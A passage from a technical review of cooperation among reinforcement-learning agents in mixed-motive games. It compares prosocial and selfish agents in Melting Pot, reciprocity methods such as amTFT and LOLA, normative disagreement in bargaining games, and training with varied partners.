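Leibo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, arguing that the prosocial agents learned only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors could exploit them in the test. That explanation doesn't fit these two games very well. A hare player earns 2 points whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from a partner that plays stag, and in the other game players who choose different composers both get nothing. The prosocial agents seem to have failed more because they stuck to a habit or played badly than because they were too generous.

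The selfish agents weren't especially adaptable either. When they visited players who always chose Stravinsky, A3C earned 1.7 and OPRE 1.3. They had probably learned to play mostly Bach, which happened to suit one of the two test scenarios.

### Where shared reward helped and where it cost

Commons Harvest in its open version gives clearer evidence of naive cooperation. Sixteen players shared the apple patches, and the ranges cover the three algorithms:

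| Players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51.2 to 65.7 | 30.0 |
| One policy in every seat | 16.1 to 16.3 | 43.7 to 65.9 | 30.3 |
| 14 focal agents, 2 greedy strangers | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16.4 to 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 focal agents, 6 greedy strangers | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13.4 | 2.3 |

Among themselves, the selfish agents did worse than agents that moved at random, presumably because they efficiently picked the last apples. The prosocial agents had learned restraint and earned three to four times as much. Two greedy strangers among sixteen players wiped out most of that advantage, and with six strangers the prosocial agents earned less than the selfish ones. The prosocial agents had apparently not learned to guard the patches, although players can zap intruders away.

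In Clean Up, the same kind of training was the only one that worked. Selfish agents of all three types earned 0.0 in training, evidently because nobody kept the river clean. An agent trained on the average of seven players' rewards gets a seventh of a point for every apple anyone eats, so it has a reason to clean. The prosocial agents earned 36.9 (A3C), 72.8 (OPRE) and 188.6 (V-MPO).

When three free riders joined four focal agents, the prosocial groups earned between 3.5 and 28.4 and the selfish groups still earned nothing. The prosocial groups cooperated naively and lost most of their training return to the free riders, but they did better than the selfish groups, which defected and had no apples to collect. In the scenario where four altruists do the cleaning, selfish V-MPO earned 280.5 and prosocial V-MPO earned 354.5. A tester who ran only that scenario might have concluded that both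 could handle the game.

Across the whole suite, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones, partly because some scenarios reward exploitation. In a Chicken scenario, for example, one focal agent joined seven players who always yield, so its best reply was to exploit them every time. The selfish agents earned 70 to 77 points and the prosocial ones 21 to 34. A car maker might well prefer the prosocial agents for its fleet despite their lower score. The prosocial agents benefited the background players in all but the chemistry and cooking games, which they had played poorly even in training.

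### Specialists

Some agents fail in a way that is neither naive cooperation nor defection, and this shows up in universalization mode, where every player uses the same policy. In the chemistry game Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reaction cycles running. Both cycles need energy, which leaks away, and players make more by combining one side product from each cycle. If nobody runs one of the cycles, the energy runs out and the food stops.

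Selfish OPRE earned 237.9 in training and 139 to 178 in the four scenarios with strangers, but only 1.5 when one policy filled every seat. V-MPO fell from 185.6 to 6.9 and A3C from 82.3 to 0.5. Leibo and colleagues attribute the game's low universalization scores to these specialists. Scores with strangers probably stayed high because the agents tested came from the whole group and each background player ran one of the cycles, so both jobs usually got done.

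The prosocial agents showed a similar pattern in Clean Up. V-MPO's return fell from 188.6 with its training partners to 13.5 when copies of one agent filled all seven seats, and OPRE's fell from 72.8 to 16.7. Presumably the agents had learned a division of labour that suited their training group, with a few cleaning while the others ate, so a copied group was either all cleaners who rarely ate or all eaters with no apples. The Commons Harvest agents had not specialised in this way, since their universalized scores stayed close to their training scores, apart from OPRE's drop from 64.0 to 43.7.

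### Melting Pot 2.0 and later results

The second version of the suite has more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues ran the same three algorithms on it, but this time only A3C and OPRE had prosocial variants. They renamed A3C to ACB and added PopArt, which V-MPO already had, to both ACB and OPRE. PopArt rescales an agent's value estimates so that one set of training settings works for games with very different reward sizes.

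With that change, ACB moved from last place to first. The order in 2021 was V-MPO, OPRE, A3C, and the new order was ACB, V-MPO, OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think that PopArt probably explains ACB's lead, and warn that they didn't tune each method carefully. A gap between two of these algorithms is therefore weak evidence about which one deals better with strangers.

The prosocial agents again scored lower overall, and again they were the only ones to learn Clean Up significantly better than chance. They also did best in versions of Commons Harvest, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result is surprising because prosocial agents did so badly there in 2021. The scenarios, algorithms and number of training runs had all changed since then, so it's hard to say which made the difference. The losses in Commons Harvest look more like a general consequence of shared reward than the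 2021 drop in Stag Hunt does.

Duque and colleagues later used the same scenarios to test agents trained on the seven-player version of Commons Harvest. They trained some agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and others with their new method, Advantage Alignment. Each test put five copies of an agent with two over-harvesting strangers. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches a random agent's score and 1 roughly matches the score of an exploiter trained for the scenario. Over two scenarios, PPO agents averaged 0.94 when trained on their own rewards and 0.39 when trained on summed rewards, while Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63.

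The new method changes the training signal. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from the same position. Ordinary PPO makes actions with a high advantage more likely. For two players, the new method replaces the agent's own advantage A¹ at step t with

A¹_t + βγ × (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) × A¹_k) × A²_t

Here A² is the co-player's advantage, and β sets how much the extra term counts. The sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with older steps counting for less. Training makes actions that help the co-player more likely if the game has gone well and less likely if it has gone badly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Neither gradient for the one-shot game has a term that depends on how the co-player has behaved.

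The comparison with the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines is less reliable. Duque and colleagues tested the best of ten training runs, as the Melting Pot contest allowed, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged three runs. The exploiter that was supposed to mark the top of the scale also averaged only 0.83. Comparing the three PPO-based methods with each other is fairer, because Duque and colleagues selected runs the same way for all three.

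*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 25 scenarios from five Melting Pot games. Its own method, which trains some agents with changing stand-ins for strangers, scored highest in 22. In all six methods, one network played every seat. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents, averaged 0.75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and OPRE averaged 0.18.

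But those scores only rank the methods against one another and don't show how the agents earned their returns. In Coins, OPRE averaged 0.92 on this scale, although it was among the Melting Pot 2.0 methods that had not learned to cooperate in that game. Raw returns for both the focal and background players would help show whether the newer agents cooperate or just defect more profitably.

Other recent papers use the same games for different purposes. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a normalized return of 84.4 percent in Clean Up for independent PPO learners, compared with 0 for COMA, a standard method, and 100 for the paper's own method. These percentages appear to be scaled from the worst method to the best, so they may not contradict the zeros that selfish agents earned in 2021. The summary gives no separate score for play with unfamiliar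 co-players. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games and tests them on a sixth. Because the game changes as well as the players, its results can't be compared directly with the original results.

### Naive or lazy?

Prosocial agents may also have done badly among strangers because they never learned to play well. Shared reward makes learning harder because, when every agent receives the group's average reward, it is difficult to tell whose actions produced it. This is known as the credit-assignment problem.

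Suppose eight players' rewards vary independently from episode to episode, each with standard deviation σ, and one agent could add Δ to its own reward by changing its behaviour. With individual rewards, the agent has to detect a gain of Δ against noise of σ. With averaged rewards, the gain shrinks to Δ/8 but the noise only to σ/√8, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √8. The agent therefore needs roughly eight times as many episodes to detect the gain with the same confidence. All the agents in the 2021 experiments had the same budget of a billion steps.

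Shared reward can also produce what researchers call lazy agents. An agent that stands idle while its teammates score still receives a reward, so the algorithm may reinforce standing idle. Leibo and colleagues mention both problems when discussing why the prosocial agents underperformed.

In the chemistry games, the prosocial agents seem to have learned poorly. In Metabolic Cycles, prosocial OPRE earned 5.1 in training, where selfish OPRE earned 237.9, and the other two prosocial agents also trailed badly. No stranger was present to exploit them, so naivety can't be the reason. We learn little more about agents like these by testing them with strangers.

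The Commons Harvest results suggest the opposite. The prosocial agents did well both in training and when one policy filled every seat, so they weren't depending on a few hard workers. Their returns collapsed only when greedy strangers arrived. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial groups earned 18.6 to 22.8 in training, but six prosocial agents joined by two defectors earned 6.2 to 6.6, slightly less than selfish agents in the same position. In this version of the game, a player who scores less in a meeting leaves the map for 200 of the 1,000 steps, so a cheated cooperator also loses time.

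Duque and colleagues report an especially clear case of naivety in a bargaining game, where two players bid for items they value differently. Both do best if each bids high only for the items it values more, but each is tempted to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards earned high returns when they played each other. Selfish PPO agents exploited them, and the cooperative agents didn't learn to stop cooperating. Selfish opponents have exploited language models trained on summed rewards in much the same way.

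Scenarios with friendly strangers offer another way to tell the explanations apart. A naive cooperator has nothing to fear from a cooperative host, so it should earn about as much there as in training. The table gives the returns of the 2021 prosocial agents in training, followed by their returns as a lone visitor among seven cooperative players:

| Game | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial V-MPO | Prosocial OPRE |
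|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, hosts who always yield | 23.8, then 26.4 | 22.3, then 33.7 | 24.7, then 21.2 |
| Stag Hunt, hosts who play stag | 26.0, then 20.9 | 25.4, then 18.1 | 41.6, then 16.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, hosts who cooperate | 20.0, then 5.7 | 18.6, then 6.0 | 22.8, then 5.5 |

In Chicken, the prosocial agents earned roughly what they had in training, as expected of naive cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their returns fell by about 70 percent or more, even though nobody was cheating them. Two players who both cooperate fully earn 3 points each per meeting, so A3C's returns equaled the payoff from nearly seven such meetings in training but only about two among the hosts.

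Laziness may explain the drop, because an agent that used to share in its teammates' points may not have learned to seek out meetings for itself. Slow firing could also explain it. When two players tie, the one who fires the interaction beam stays on the map and the other has to leave, so a visitor that fires more slowly than its hosts would spend much of the episode out of the game. Agapiou and colleagues also note, about the newer version of this scenario, that items that stand for cooperation can run short when everyone collects them. But the prosocial agents presumably collected the same items in training, so a shortage explains the drop only if the hosts were quicker to grab them.

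The evidence on laziness is therefore mixed, and the answer probably depends on the game. Even within one game, the same objective has given very different results. In the Commons Harvest comparison by Duque and colleagues, two prosocial baselines from Melting Pot 2.0 averaged 0.94 and 0.52, and PPO with summed rewards averaged 0.39. If naivety alone explained the losses, the choice of algorithm shouldn't matter that much.

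Future tests could settle the question more directly by recording what the agents do as well as what they score. They could count the meetings an agent starts, the apples it picks, the time it spends cleaning and the steps it spends off the map. A naive cooperator would be as active among strangers as in training and would lose points only when another agent cheats it, while a lazy agent would do little even among friendly hosts.

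## When reciprocity works only between agents trained alike

An agent can avoid both naive cooperation and defection if its cooperation depends on what its partner does. Some researchers build this reciprocity in by hand, and others change the training so that agents learn it. Either way, the agents tend to cooperate with partners trained the same way and to limit their losses against defectors. They have more trouble with reciprocators that learned to count different behavior as cooperation.

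### Tit-for-tat from two learned policies

The strategy that Lerer and Peysakhovich call amTFT switches between a cooperative policy and a selfish one, depending on how much its partner has gained from cheating. At each step, it compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's seat. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from that point. Half of the simulations begin with the partner's real action and half with the cooperative one, and in all of them both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the debit for that step:

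D_t = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

Q(s, a) is the partner's expected future reward if it takes action a in state s and both players then cooperate, and a_C is the cooperative action. The agent adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold T, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. It chooses k so that the punishment reduces the partner's reward by more than α times what the partner gained, with α greater than 1. A higher T makes the agent more tolerant of its own estimation errors but lets a partner cheat a little without being punished. A higher α deters cheating more strongly but makes false alarms more harmful.

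In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of punishment takes away only 1.8 points at today's value, which isn't enough to deter it, but two rounds take away 3.42. Over ten rounds against always defect, an agent that punishes for two rounds and then cooperates again would earn 6 points, while always defect would earn 26. Always defect would earn only 14 against tit-for-tat, though it could earn 30 against either agent by cooperating instead. The agent is more exposed than tit-for-tat because it resumes cooperation on schedule, whatever its partner did during the punishment.

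Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain conditions, even a partner who knows everything about an amTFT agent can do no better than to cooperate while the agent cooperates and defect while it punishes. If such a pair starts out cooperating and nothing goes wrong by chance, it cooperates forever. The central condition is that in every state

V(C, C) − V(D, D) > d* / γ

V is the partner's expected discounted return when both players cooperate or when both defect, d* is the most the partner can gain from a single deviation, and γ is the discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, d* is 2 and the left side of the condition is 2/(1 − γ), so the condition holds whenever γ is above one half.

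The proof also assumes that the agent has exact policies and values, but in practice it has neural-network approximations. It further assumes that the selfish policies are best responses to each other for as long as a punishment lasts. The agent must know its partner's rewards to calculate the debits, and the partner must be able to return a favour directly. Le Gléau and colleagues study games in which A can help B but B can help only C, and two-player tit-for-tat fails there.

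The most important assumption for play with strangers is that cooperative policies are interchangeable. Any cooperative policy for one player must work with any cooperative policy for the other, and every such pair must divide the total payoff in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that otherwise the players must also agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem their paper leaves open.

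### The amTFT tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins against pure cooperators, selfish agents and a second kind of reciprocator, Grim. Grim compares each of its partner's actions with the one its own cooperative policy would have taken, and at the first difference it switches to the selfish policy for good. Each pairing played 1,000 games. The table gives the average score of the agent named in the row:

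| Agent | With pure cooperator | With selfish agent | With amTFT | With Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| Selfish agent | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

A partner playing with amTFT earned 65 points by cooperating throughout and 32 by grabbing every coin. amTFT earned 69 with a pure cooperator, about what a second pure cooperator would have earned, so it didn't take advantage of partners that never retaliate.

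Grim was meant to reciprocate but scored almost exactly like a selfish agent, even when paired with a copy of itself. A player in Coins can reach the same coin by several routes, and Grim treats an unexpected route as a betrayal. amTFT ignores such differences because it judges an action by what the partner gains from it.

Results were weaker in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. amTFT lost 11 points to a selfish agent, while the pure cooperator lost 26. But amTFT's partner scored −4 whether that partner always cooperated or always competed, so there was no reward for cooperating with amTFT in the tournament. The paper's summary table lists that reward as 2.5, and rounding can't explain the difference.

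In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent estimates a situation's value to its partner by swapping the two roles in its own value function. It adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a hostile one. Like amTFT, it switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps when the partner's behaviour has harmed it too much.

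In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, the cooperative policy alone scored 0.7 a round against a selfish learner, which scored 3.7. With switching, the two together scored 5.99 of a possible 6, compared with a total of 2 for two selfish learners. In a small version of Clean Up, though, the pair's total was 18 ± 5 with the cooperative policy alone and 16 ± 2 with switching. The difference is well within the spread, but it fits Morri and colleagues' explanation that punishment helps less when the difficulty is dividing the work. The selfish partner kept learning throughout, so these results show that the agent can teach a partner to cooperate, but not how it would do with a stranger that has finished learning.

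Eccles and colleagues train "imitators" to reciprocate by giving them an extra reward that shrinks with the squared difference between their own niceness and their partner's. An action counts as nice if it raises the other player's expected return. Selfish agents that learned alongside imitators became more cooperative, although in Coins they fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. When training continued without the imitators, the selfish agents in the larger games went back to free riding. The learned measure of niceness works only if both player positions have the same observations and payoffs, which rules out asymmetric games.

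### Learning how the partner will learn

The previous section's calculation showed why two independent learners drift into defection: at the start of training, neither responds much to the other's moves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, address this with a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent chooses its update by looking at its return after the partner's next learning step. Its update is

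Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ denotes the agent's policy parameters, V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected returns, and δ and η are the step sizes of the agent and its partner. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to the agent's and the partner's parameters.

The first term is the ordinary gradient that an independent learner would follow. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would affect the partner's next update. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to defect after the partner defects, the partner has less to gain from defecting. The partner's next update then moves it towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. The second term includes this benefit of retaliating in the agent's gradient.

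Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round and ordinary learners −1.98. By the researchers' count, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and ordinary learners 20.8 percent. In the game Coins, about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from indiscriminate collecting. The share fell to about 60 percent when the agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

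LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against other learning algorithms, but those opponents were still learning. In a zero-shot test no agent updates, so a LOLA agent can't shape its partner's training and must use the policy it has already learned. LOLA's model of its partner is also wrong whenever the partner is not an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each LOLA agent updates as if it could steer the other without adapting in return.

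Several later methods train agents to steer a learning partner over longer periods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports results for trained agents from two of these methods, Shaper and M-FOS, in a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. Shaper agents earned 16.48 with their own kind, and M-FOS agents earned 16.25 with theirs. When the two kinds met, the Shaper agent earned 7.32 and the M-FOS agent 5.08. Neither agent could update its policy during the match, but both had a memory and could still change their behaviour.

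Agents sometimes do better with partners trained by a different method. Agents from a third method, GS, earned nothing with other GS agents but 20.23 with Shaper agents, which earned 28.61. These results come from a single evaluation trial with five training seeds, so they are stronger evidence that compatibility varies than they are for any ranking of the methods.

An agent can also steer its partner without reciprocating. Against ordinary learners, Shaper and its partner earned almost the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with medians of 22.29 and 21.99, but in Coins Shaper earned 3.46 while its partner lost 1.73. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one partner's average reward was 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

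### Two fair agents who earn nothing

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one outcome that everybody would call cooperation. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) look at games that have several such outcomes, where the players prefer different ones. They call these games bargaining problems.

Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

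Which agreement is fair depends on the welfare function, a formula for scoring how good an outcome is for the group. A utilitarian function adds up both players' points, so it scores Bach higher, 5 to 4. An egalitarian function counts only the worse-off player's points, so it scores Stravinsky higher, 2 to 1. If one company trains a utilitarian agent for the first seat and another trains an egalitarian agent for the second, each agent does well with partners trained to its own standard. When the two play each other, neither tries to cheat, but they choose different composers in every round and earn nothing.

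Symmetric games have an obvious compromise. If one agreement gives the players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see gives each 2.5 on average. Every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player gets which payoff, favours this compromise. In the asymmetric game, a coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. This is the outcome that maximises the product of their payoffs, so a third respectable standard leads to a third outcome.

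Impartiality rules out some demands. If one agreement gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player might prefer the latter, but no impartial function would rank it higher. Stastny and colleagues therefore reserve the term normative disagreement for conflicts between standards that each have some merit.

### What the cross-play tests found

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA and with a version of amTFT that can take any welfare function as its cooperative goal. They compared self-play with cross-play scores, and split the cross-play pairs by whether the two agents followed the same welfare function. To avoid favouring one standard, they gave each pair its best score under any welfare function used in that game:

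score = max over w of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max w − w(π_d)]

w(π) is the welfare the pair achieved, w(π_d) is the welfare when cooperation fails, and max w is the most that any pair could achieve. In the asymmetric composer game, a pair that always agrees on Bach scores 1 by the utilitarian standard, and a pair that never agrees scores 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents generally still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores were somewhat lower than self-play scores when the agents shared a welfare function, and much lower when they didn't.

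The more complex of those games is a variant of Coins. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total. An inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total, lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then. The table gives the scores of amTFT agents, with one seat in the rows and the other in the columns:

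| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Norm-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Norm-adaptive | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequity-averse agents 0.95, but a mixed pair scored only 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. The likely reason is that the agents clash only when the disadvantaged player claims compensation. A utilitarian agent in that seat never takes the disputed coins, so its partner has nothing to punish.

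amTFT fails in opposite ways in the two bargaining games. In the composer game, it doesn't react to a partner that insists on Stravinsky, because the partner gains nothing by insisting. The agent records no debit and keeps choosing Bach. In the coin game, it overreacts to a partner that takes a disagreement coin. The partner does gain from this, so the agent classes it as cheating and punishes the partner for following a defensible rule.

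Agents can also disagree even when their developers wanted the same thing. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the composer game its training runs produced different agreements, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair of agents from different runs cooperated.

The size of the drops depends partly on choices in the experiment. Stastny and colleagues tuned the training for the best self-play results and discarded utilitarian runs in the composer game that had learned the egalitarian outcome, which made the groups more distinct. Nearly all the LOLA agents in the coin variant were egalitarian, so sorting them by welfare function made little difference. But the failure in the composer game doesn't depend on these choices, because it follows directly from the payoffs.

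### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their example is amTFT with a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If its partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them.

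Suppose both agents in the composer game accept either standard, and each picks one by a fair coin toss at the start and after every mismatch. They disagree in the first round half the time, in the second a quarter of the time, and so on, so they lose one round on average. In the experiments, norm-adaptive agents came close to the best possible outcomes, and coordination failed only when the two agents shared no welfare function.

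In the coin variant, the failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent became norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did. Flexibility may lower scores where there was no disagreement, since a utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian and 0.69 with a norm-adaptive partner. The table has no margins of error, so this difference could be noise.

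Agents can also settle such disputes through a shared habit. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open language models play a similar game, with opera and football as the options. When asked for an immediate answer, 11 of the 12 mixed pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, the first seat's favourite, whichever model sat there. Opera was also listed first, so the models may have favoured the first label. Such a habit avoids the zero payoff, but the problem would return with a stranger that lacks the habit, and the same seat gets the worse deal every time.

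### Why flexibility can be exploited

A norm-adaptive agent gives way to a stubborn one. If the first player in the composer game accepts both standards and the second accepts only the egalitarian one, they end up at Stravinsky with 2 points each. The first player gets more than it would from permanent disagreement, but only half of what it would have received at Bach. A developer who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and if every developer does so, their agents will disagree again.

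Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this trade-off. Suppose that the two utilitarian policies form an equilibrium, as do the two egalitarian ones, and that the first player's utilitarian policy meets the second player's egalitarian policy. The first player can't average more than 2 points a round. If it could, it would gain by switching to the utilitarian policy from the egalitarian pair, where it earns 2, and that pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can't average more than 1. Together they can earn at most 3 points a round, while either agreement would give them at least 4.

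A policy that reaches an efficient agreement with both kinds of partner must therefore give up this protection, and some partner can profit by holding out. The limit applies even if the agents can talk to each other. It is only an upper limit, and agents that don't try to accommodate each other may earn much less, as the zeros in the composer game show.

### Telling brittle reciprocity from naive cooperation

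To tell a brittle reciprocator from a naive cooperator, a tester needs at least two kinds of stranger and the scores of both players:

| Agent under test | With copies of itself | Against a defector | With reciprocators trained differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive cooperator | High | Very low, while the defector gains | High |
| Brittle reciprocator | High | Near the score for mutual defection | Low for both players |
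| Conditional cooperator | High | Near the score for mutual defection | High |

Lerer and Peysakhovich's pure cooperator fits the first row, since it did well with a copy of itself and with amTFT but lost heavily to the selfish agent. The Shaper and M-FOS agents show the third column's pattern for brittle reciprocity, because both earned less than half as much with that column's type of partner as with their own kind. SelfMatch and Safety cover only the first two columns, so a brittle reciprocator can pass both.

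Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, used a test of this kind for a method related to LOLA. On larger Coins boards, their strictest standard required trained agents to earn a normalized return of at least 0.2 with each other and at least −0.2 against an agent that always defects. But the handshake agent would pass a similar test in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it refuses to cooperate with any friendly stranger who doesn't know the password. Aghajohari and colleagues also ran a league with agents from two other methods, on the smallest board.

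When an agent scores low with another reciprocator, the other agent may be the cause. amTFT earned −14 against Grim, the same as against a selfish agent, but Grim also took 109 points from pure cooperators, so the −14 alone doesn't show that amTFT fails to cooperate with reciprocators. Before using a reciprocator as a background player, a tester should check that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and with at least one reciprocator from another source.

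The average over separately trained pairs can hide the pattern too. Wolski and colleagues describe the usual layout, a grid of all training runs against one another, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores elsewhere. Suppose ten runs of one method learn the composer game, five settling on Bach and five on Stravinsky. Of the 90 off-diagonal cells, 40 pair agents that agree and score 1, and 50 pair agents that disagree and score 0. The average is 0.44, which makes all the agents look like mediocre partners. If the tester sorts the runs by the composer they settled on, the grid shows two groups whose members cooperate perfectly within their own group and never with the other.

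Asymmetric games also need results for each seating. In the coin variant, the utilitarian and inequity-averse agents average 0.52 over their two seatings, but neither seating's score is close to 0.52.

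## When training against varied partners yields conditional cooperation

An agent that always trains with the same partner can come to depend on that partner's habits, so developers have tried training agents with many different partners. Whether this helps in mixed-motive games depends on how the partners differ.

### Variety in cooperative games

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents, with each population's members playing together. Their games included Overcooked, in which two cooks earn the same reward for every soup they deliver, and HarvestPatch, a six-player game related to Commons Harvest. They then matched agents with partners from other populations. In HarvestPatch, one agent from one population joined five from another.

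Larger populations produced better agents in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, a team contest where the Elo rating rose from 751 for an agent trained alone to 1,123 for one trained in a population of eight. In HarvestPatch, population size had no detectable effect on rewards (p = 1.0), although larger populations were clearly more varied by the study's own measure.

That measure is expected action variation, roughly the chance that two agents from the population choose different actions in the same situation. It compares actions, which can be a poor guide to strategy. Two greedy harvesters count as varied if they walk to the apples by different routes, while a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator count as identical when they play together, because neither ever meets a defection. All the HarvestPatch agents learned by the same algorithm to maximise their own apples, so a larger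 population probably just added more harvesters with similar strategies. The test partners came from the same procedure, so they were new individuals of a kind the agents had already met in training.

Later work on cooperative games adds this variety deliberately. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained six Overcooked partners by self-play on many randomly generated kitchens. They saved copies from early, middle and late in training so that some partners would play poorly. They then trained a new agent with this frozen pool, again on many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner.

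In a simpler foraging game, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on familiar and new maps, with familiar and new partners, in all four combinations. Agents trained on a single map failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play on many maps handled new goals but did worse with a new partner. When both changed, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with the pool.

In Overcooked, 73 people recruited online played with six different agents, and the pool-trained agent earned the highest score. Those people were true strangers, unlike the partner agents that Zhang and colleagues held out for testing, which came from the same procedure as the pool and differed only in their random seed.

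A simple classifier could predict from the pool-trained agent's memory whether its partner came from early, middle or late training, and the classifier's accuracy rose as the episode went on. The agent used this information to help its partner. With a weak partner, for example, it preferred to finish filling one pot so that at least one soup got cooked. Agents in Overcooked share a reward, so they gain nothing by using such knowledge against each other. In a mixed-motive game, an agent could also use it to exploit its partner, so success in Overcooked is weak evidence of how the method would do in a social dilemma.

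### Random partners and learning partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues describe a kind of partner variety that does lead to cooperation in a social dilemma. Their agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives them nothing. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Compared with defecting, cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

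Each learning agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one strategy, which reacts only to the previous round. Five probabilities define such a strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The experimenters draw each one at random between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told which partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves, using a network that remembers the whole episode.

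Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement. A2C is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and each agent trained with it pursued only its own reward. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict upcoming moves and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifts its choices towards moves with higher predicted rewards. The network was pretrained on 200,000 games between random strategies.

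Both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other, averaged over ten seeds. Without the random partners, the learners ended in mutual defection, as independent learners usually do in this game. They also defected on each other when the experimenters kept the varied pool but labelled each partner. The label listed all the probabilities of a random strategy and was blank for another learner.

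In the ablation without random partners, the experimenters also replaced the predictive method's preliminary games with random moves, so either change could have caused its collapse. A2C had no preliminary games and also collapsed, which makes the missing partners the more likely cause.

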